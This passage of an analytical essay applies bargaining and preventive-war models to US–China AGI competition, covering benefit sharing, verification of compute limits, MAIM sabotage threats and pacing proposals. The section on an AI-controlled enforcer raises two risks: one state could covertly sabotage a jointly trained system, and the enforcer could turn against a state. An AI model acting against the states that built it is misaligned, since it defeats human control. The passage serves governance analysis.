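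If the rival were certain about the first two points, the same reassurance would leave the risk at 30 percent. Modest measures might therefore work now but fail later, as evidence that AGI is close makes the rival more certain. But a promise may not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until then.

### Deals before anyone knows who will win

The two states might find it easier to agree before they know which of them will lead. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research organization Forethought, gives an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both states value every tenfold increase in resources equally, so each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the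 gamble. Together they need only 200, so the gain from a deal is 9,800 units, or 98 percent of the total.

The gain shrinks as one side pulls ahead, from about 60 percent of the total when one state has a 90 percent chance of winning to about 9 percent when its chance is 99 percent. Both sides prefer an even split only while each has at least about an 8 percent chance of winning. Forethought calculates that, whatever the odds are today, both should expect the gain to fall if they wait. The leading state may want to hold out for better terms, but the other can offer it a larger share for agreeing early.

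This gain comes entirely from the assumption about risk. A government that valued every unit equally would see no advantage in a guaranteed 5,000 units over an even chance of 10,000, unless the deal also saved it from a war.

Once one state knows it has won, it could keep its 5,000 units or break the deal and take nearly everything. With the same attitude to risk, it would break the deal only if it was more than about 92 percent sure of success, assuming failure would leave it with 1 unit. A decisive strategic advantage would give it that confidence, and Forethought accepts that the winner would have a strong reason to defect.

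One remedy is for the two states to grow in proportion and answer small violations with small retaliations, so that neither gains such an advantage. This fails if a state can secretly build what it needs to pull ahead. Even when it works, it prevents the shift in power rather than making a promise credible after the shift.

A limited agreement would require less trust. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if an AI agreement had a similar review, whichever state had become stronger by then could demand better terms, so both might race to become the stronger one. Forethought is unsure, but more hopeful than not, that a resource-sharing deal could hold.

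### Paying the rival not to race

Other proposals would have the leader offer something in return for an end to the race. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (michel, 2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes between sharing benefits and sharing power. Benefits include money, medical technology and monitored access to American AI models, which help the recipient without greatly changing the balance between the two states. Sharing power means giving the other state technology, military capabilities or control rights that make it significantly stronger. The essay argues that benefits alone probably would not persuade China to give up its most advanced AI work, since the United States could later break the agreement and leave China with little in return.

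In Powell's model, a benefit that the leader can cut off is only as reliable as the leader's promise to continue it. Power that the leader cannot take back makes Δ smaller, so the rival is safer even if relations later break down. But like a state giving up a mountain pass, the leader then has to worry that the rival might use its new strength to demand more.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests small, reversible steps, in which China would at first halt its program but not dismantle it. It leaves open how promises could stay credible as one state approaches a decisive advantage. Clare, Manning and Dennis write in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that even basic questions about how benefit-sharing would work and whether it is feasible remain unexplored.

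Sharing knowledge might work better than paying money. If the leader pays its rival every year not to race, it can stop paying once the rival is too far behind to catch up. A rival that foresees this has little reason to accept the deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The shared knowledge preserves the rival's threat to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep honoring the bargain. Neither state needs to monitor the other perfectly. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have given up nuclear weapons use civilian nuclear technology.

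Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has little need for a deal, and a rival that has almost caught up presumably prefers its chances in the race. A discontinuous takeoff could make the gap too large before the shared knowledge could help. The rival's threat in this model is to race, not to attack, so the bargain helps avert a preventive war only if the rival's ability to race keeps power from shifting too far.

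Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing knowledge about AI safety as a signal of cooperative intentions. They compare this to sharing permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These links hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest's reasoning implies that an aggressive leader would gladly send the same signal. Still, the knowledge would help the rival whatever the leader intended, and it could reduce the separate danger that someone loses control of an AI.

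### AI as the enforcer

*Freeing Thucydides*, a LessWrong essay, argues that AI could supply the enforcement that agreements between rival states lack, an idea it credits to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. States would give weapons to an AI system that would follow agreed rules indefinitely. The American states did something similar when they handed control of military force to a federal government.

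Forethought describes a version in which the United States and China jointly create an impartial, AI-controlled military. A human world police force strong enough for this job would be tempting to capture, but Forethought hopes the two states could make a jointly designed AI tamper-proof and easy to verify. If so, Powell's first assumption, that neither state can bind itself, would no longer hold.

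The rival would first have to trust the enforcer. Inspecting an AI's weights does not by itself reveal how it will behave, and one state might sabotage a jointly trained system without the other noticing. Any method of checking the enforcer would also need checking. *Freeing Thucydides* reasonably replies that the states need only enough confidence to prefer the deal to the alternative. But that threshold may be very high, because a state that was wrong would have helped arm an enforcer that might turn against it.

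The two states would also have to build, test and arm the enforcer before power shifted, while the leader still needed the rival's agreement. According to the essay, faster change usually makes commitment problems worse, but higher stakes should increase the pressure to negotiate. A reader replied that higher stakes could instead make the fear of losing intolerable, so that the situation "ends in fire." The reader also asked whether AI would improve coordination faster than it raised the risk of one actor taking everything. Nobody has shown that it would. One reason for doubt is that an AI able to police two nuclear powers would probably be almost as advanced as the AI that gave the leader its advantage, and the leader would probably have it first.

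## Whether a verified agreement could prevent the shift, and what follows for current proposals

Unlike a promise of restraint, a limit on AI development only has to hold while the two states can still punish each other. If neither state builds the systems that would make it dominant, the shift in power never happens. Each state has to believe that the other is keeping to the limit, but neither has to trust a dominant state to behave well.

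### How good verification has to be

The danger in any such agreement is breakout, a secret or sudden move beyond the limit before others can detect it and respond. A very patient rival can tolerate a breakout no larger than the threshold from Powell's condition, which is about d/(1 − d), or 0.25 if war destroys a fifth of the stakes. In an appendix, Powell derives the same bound for a state that loses power suddenly by giving up a strategic position. Verification therefore has to catch cheating before the gain exceeds that bound, but it doesn't have to catch every violation.

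The faster AI advances, the less time a rival has to detect cheating and respond. Suppose cheating would raise the leader's chance of winning by 0.1 a year, and the rival needs a year to detect it and respond. The breakout is then 0.1, which is tolerable. If power shifted ten times faster, the rival would have to detect the cheating and respond within three months. In a discontinuous takeoff, a jump of 0.6 might happen between one inspection and the next. Inspectors would then have to detect the preparations, such as a large stock of undeclared chips, before the jump happened.

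The bound also assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today. If breakout let the leader win without destruction, a rival facing a leader with a 30 percent chance of winning today could tolerate a rise of only 14 percentage points in that chance.

In practice, the rival will not know whether the leader is cheating. If it puts the chance at q and cares only about its average result, it attacks when

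q × Δ > d/(1 − d)

With Δ = 0.6 and d = 0.2, the rival attacks if it thinks cheating is more than about 42 percent likely. If it starts out 60 percent sure of cheating, and an inspection that would catch four out of five secret projects finds nothing, its estimate falls to about 23 percent and it holds back. If the inspection would catch only 55 percent of them, finding nothing still lowers the estimate to about 40 percent, just low enough to prevent an attack. These figures are generous because they assume the leader offers the rival the best terms it credibly can.

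### When a state can hide its build-up

Powell's basic model takes the shift in power as given, while the political scientists Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro treat it as a choice. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains their reasoning. A military build-up takes time, so a stronger state that can see it can attack before the new weapons are ready. A state considering a build-up knows this and doesn't start. In their model, a fully visible build-up therefore never leads to preventive war.

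This works only if the threat to attack is credible, so Powell's condition still matters. If war would harm the rival more than the shift would, the leader can build openly and the rival will tolerate it, which also avoids war.

War becomes possible when the build-up can be hidden. A rival that never attacked without proof would encourage secret projects, but one that acts on suspicion will sometimes attack a state that has no project. Debs and Monteiro see the 2003 invasion of Iraq as such a case, since the Bush administration believed in a weapons program that did not exist. The political scientist David Lake objected that everyone in the administration was convinced the program existed, rather than merely suspecting it. If Lake is right, inspections may not prevent such a war, because a government that is already sure a program exists may ignore inspectors who find nothing.

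Debs and Monteiro revise Powell's explanation of war by adding secrecy, which he set aside. In their account, the inability to make binding promises is not enough to cause war if the rising state can choose not to rise and others can check that it hasn't.

Kocher used their argument to play down the risk of an American preventive war against China. The main danger Kocher saw was a Chinese navy able to project power globally, which would be easy to observe and take decades to build. AGI is less reassuring because rivals can see data centers but not better algorithms, and the final step to a decisive capability might come too quickly for anyone to respond. Data centers also have ordinary commercial uses, so building them proves little about a government's intentions. And because private companies are doing much of the work for profit, a government might be unable or unwilling to stop them even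 under threat. In that respect AGI is closer to Powell's original model, in which nobody decides whether power shifts.

### Inspecting AI without exposing secrets

Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about inspections. In the Perry World House collection, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology falls in this zone when its military and civilian versions look alike and both are integrated throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then need to look closely to tell the versions apart, and a close look reveals much more than whether the agreement is being kept. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces. Inspectors of a general-purpose AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which could expose both commercial secrets and military weaknesses.

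Katzke and Futerman use the same framework and accept that controlling AI in general would probably fail, but they think a superintelligence project would be different. With today's methods, it would need the largest data centers, which satellites can see, and it would not be part of the wider economy until it succeeded. States could protect some secrets by keeping the computers that train frontier models separate from those that run military AI. For further evidence, Katzke and Futerman suggest whistleblowers, independent auditors and on-chip governance, meaning features built into AI chips that record or restrict their use.

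They also argue that states can cooperate even when each has considerable doubt that the other will. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. But the threshold is this low only because racing alone is worth just 2. If it were worth 9, the threshold would be 50 percent, and if it were worth more than 10, a state would race even if it were certain that the other was holding back. A government that thought it could control superintelligence might well value racing alone that highly.

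The main disagreement is whether inspectors can enforce a useful limit by counting and locating chips, without examining the software. Verifying what the chips are used for without revealing the computation itself is much harder than counting them, and no two rival states have a working system for it. A limit on computing power would also weaken over time. If the amount needed for a given capability halved every year, a cap set at a tenth of what AGI requires today would stop working after a little over three years. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder.

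Vaynman and Volpe make a narrower proposal. They want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. They argue that policy can separate military and civilian technology in this way even when that is not its aim. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while space rockets remained above ground. For AI, the cartel might require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on distinctive hardware or stay on isolated networks, with regular audits. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt these standards to get advanced military AI from its members, and companies would join to keep access to valuable markets.

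This could make AI-enabled weapons easier to count, but it would not limit a civilian AGI that could design new ones. Vaynman and Volpe also state that the cartel works only if cheating brings small, short-lived gains and AGI does not give the first state a massive advantage. In Powell's terms, the shift in power (Δ) must be small, so the cartel is least likely to work when the shift is large, which is the case people fear most.

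### Slowing a race without removing the motive for war

An agreement to develop AI more cautiously may sound like an agreement to prevent the shift in power, but it can leave the shift untouched. The difference is clear in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report. Two countries each choose a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets A, and the other gets B. If either chooses the faster pace, both pay a cost c for the greater risk of disaster. If only one does, the cautious country's chance of coming first falls from one half to x. Each country speeds up, whatever the other does, if

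(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, so the left side is 1.6. If c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries race and get 5 on average, although they would get 6 if both were cautious. If c is 2, caution becomes the best response to caution, but racing is still the best response to racing. This case resembles Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, and verification helps here because each country will be cautious if it can see that the other is too.

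But even when both countries are cautious, exactly one develops AGI in this model, and the loser still gets a payoff of 2. The loser has no option to attack, so the model cannot show what a country would do if it realized it was about to lose. The table compares how several changes would affect the race and the motive for preventive war.

| Change | Effect on the race | Effect on the rival's motive for war |
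|---|---|---|
| Both fear disaster more (higher c) | Slower | No weaker, and perhaps stronger if the rival fears the leader will lose control |
| Coming second is less costly (smaller A − B) | Slower | Weaker if the gap in military power also shrinks |
| Speeding up helps less (higher x) | Slower | Little change once one side is clearly ahead |
| Each can verify the other's pace | Slower if both prefer mutual caution | Weaker only if this also prevents a large breakout |

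Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which AGI might arrive in any round and cautious development can have a higher payoff until it does. Suppose c is again 1 and each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, cooperation can last only if the payoff per round from caution is at least about 0.07 higher than from speeding up. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be at least 0.6. Cooperation therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to set up inspections early.

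### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues propose preventing the shift by threat instead of by treaty, an approach they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state would not try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect rivals to sabotage the attempt by secretly corrupting the training of its models or physically damaging its data centers. This is very close to Debs and Monteiro's account of how states deter a visible build-up, and it needs the same conditions. The rival must see the project in time, be able to stop it, and prefer stopping it to living with the result.

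The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr doubts that these conditions would hold. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that it would be difficult to hit enough targets and to know when to strike. A state could also escape the threat by finishing before its rivals act, so MAIM might encourage states to sprint. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war. Mazarr adds that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Cold War stability rested on each side's ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, known as a secure second strike, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM relies on both sides remaining able and willing to strike first.

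Root's model of the race gives another reason for caution. In its simplest version, both states end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding the option of a preemptive strike makes the outcome worse. The states in this model actually carry out sabotage, whereas under MAIM the threat of sabotage is supposed to make it unnecessary.

MAIM is more plausible as a way to enforce an agreed limit than as a substitute for one. A treaty would settle in advance what counts as a violation, and inspections would provide better evidence of one. Enforcement would still be dangerous, but a state would be less likely to attack over a misunderstanding.

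Mazarr's proposal includes formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI projects. Such a promise from the state that may be losing power is no easier to believe than the leader's promise of restraint, because a large shift would give that state a strong reason to break it. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, but expects superintelligence to emerge through many uneven steps, none of which would bring absolute dominance. The proposal is much stronger if that forecast is right.

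### Riding out the transition or slowing it down

Frelinger and Mueller propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy, in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to limit AI or to win the race.

These two measures change different parts of the model. Protecting data centers makes an attack less likely to succeed, but success may have to be very unlikely to deter the rival. In the earlier example, the rival gets 0.56 from a successful attack and 0.28 from waiting. If a failed attack would leave it with 0.2, it attacks whenever its chance of success is above about 22 percent. If failure would leave it with nothing, the threshold is 50 percent. Protecting data centers therefore works better when the rival also expects serious retaliation.

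Countermeasures can reduce Δ itself if the side that is falling behind has them. If the United States were falling behind, its own countermeasures would give it less reason to attack. If it were ahead, only China's countermeasures would reassure China, and some American ones, such as better missile defenses, might alarm it. A leader following this strategy would have to accept, or even welcome, measures that make its rival safer.

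Protecting AI infrastructure also conflicts with another form of reassurance. In the Perry World House collection, Mueller notes that a leader could deliberately leave its infrastructure open to attack, so that others could punish it for misbehaving. This would be difficult in practice, since the American AI industry is large, has many backups and belongs mostly to private companies.

The calls to pace AI development concern how fast the shift happens. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the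 companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A wait of this kind would give evaluators time to find dangerous flaws, and might break a very fast takeoff into steps that other states could follow. But four waits would add only 8 to 12 months, and a slower shift can still cause war if the final balance of power is the same. Waits would do more to prevent war if they let the rival catch up, because Δ would then be smaller. But a leader might refuse to wait alone, because a rival that kept going could catch up and then overtake it.

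National rules could still make an international agreement easier. Evaluators inside companies would gain experience with the kind of checks that foreign inspectors might one day need, although a rival would have little reason to trust another government's evaluators. The open letter's request for international tools addresses this lack of trust more directly, and it suggests that many people in the industry think the existing tools are inadequate.

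### The cost of keeping the peace forever

Even an agreement that prevented any shift in power might not remove every motive for war, because the endless cost of deterrence could still tempt a state to attack. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of the two states' combined resources that they spend on arms. Let a be the advantage of attacking, measured as the difference between a state's chance of winning if it arms for war and attacks and its chance if the other state does so. For very patient states, Powell shows that at least one will prefer war if

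d < m₁ + m₂ + (1 − d)a

Suppose war destroys a fifth of the stakes and the two states together spend 6 percent of their resources on arms. If a is 0.1, the right side is 0.14 and there is peace. If a is 0.2, the right side is 0.22 and at least one state prefers to attack. A permanent arms race would therefore be more dangerous if AI increased the advantage of striking first. But much AI spending also benefits the civilian economy, and only the part that a state could stop after eliminating its enemy counts as a cost of deterrence.

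Inspectors would cost far less than an arms race, so the expense of permanent monitoring probably would not create this temptation. The larger loss could be the growth that both states give up by not building AGI. Powell's model does not include this loss, but a simple extension can. Suppose that two equally strong states each get half of today's output under a permanent ban, and one considers a war that it has an even chance of winning and that would destroy a fifth of total output. If the winner took the remaining output and could then double it by safely building AGI, fighting would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8 of today's output to each state, compared with 0.5 under the ban. War would be attractive if AGI raised the remaining output by more than 25 percent. If war destroyed half of total output, AGI would have to more than double what remained.

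Both states would do better to lift the ban together than to fight over who breaks it. A limit with an agreed way to relax it as safety and inspections improve would therefore be less dangerous than a permanent ban. But they would have to relax it in step, or they would only postpone the shift in power.
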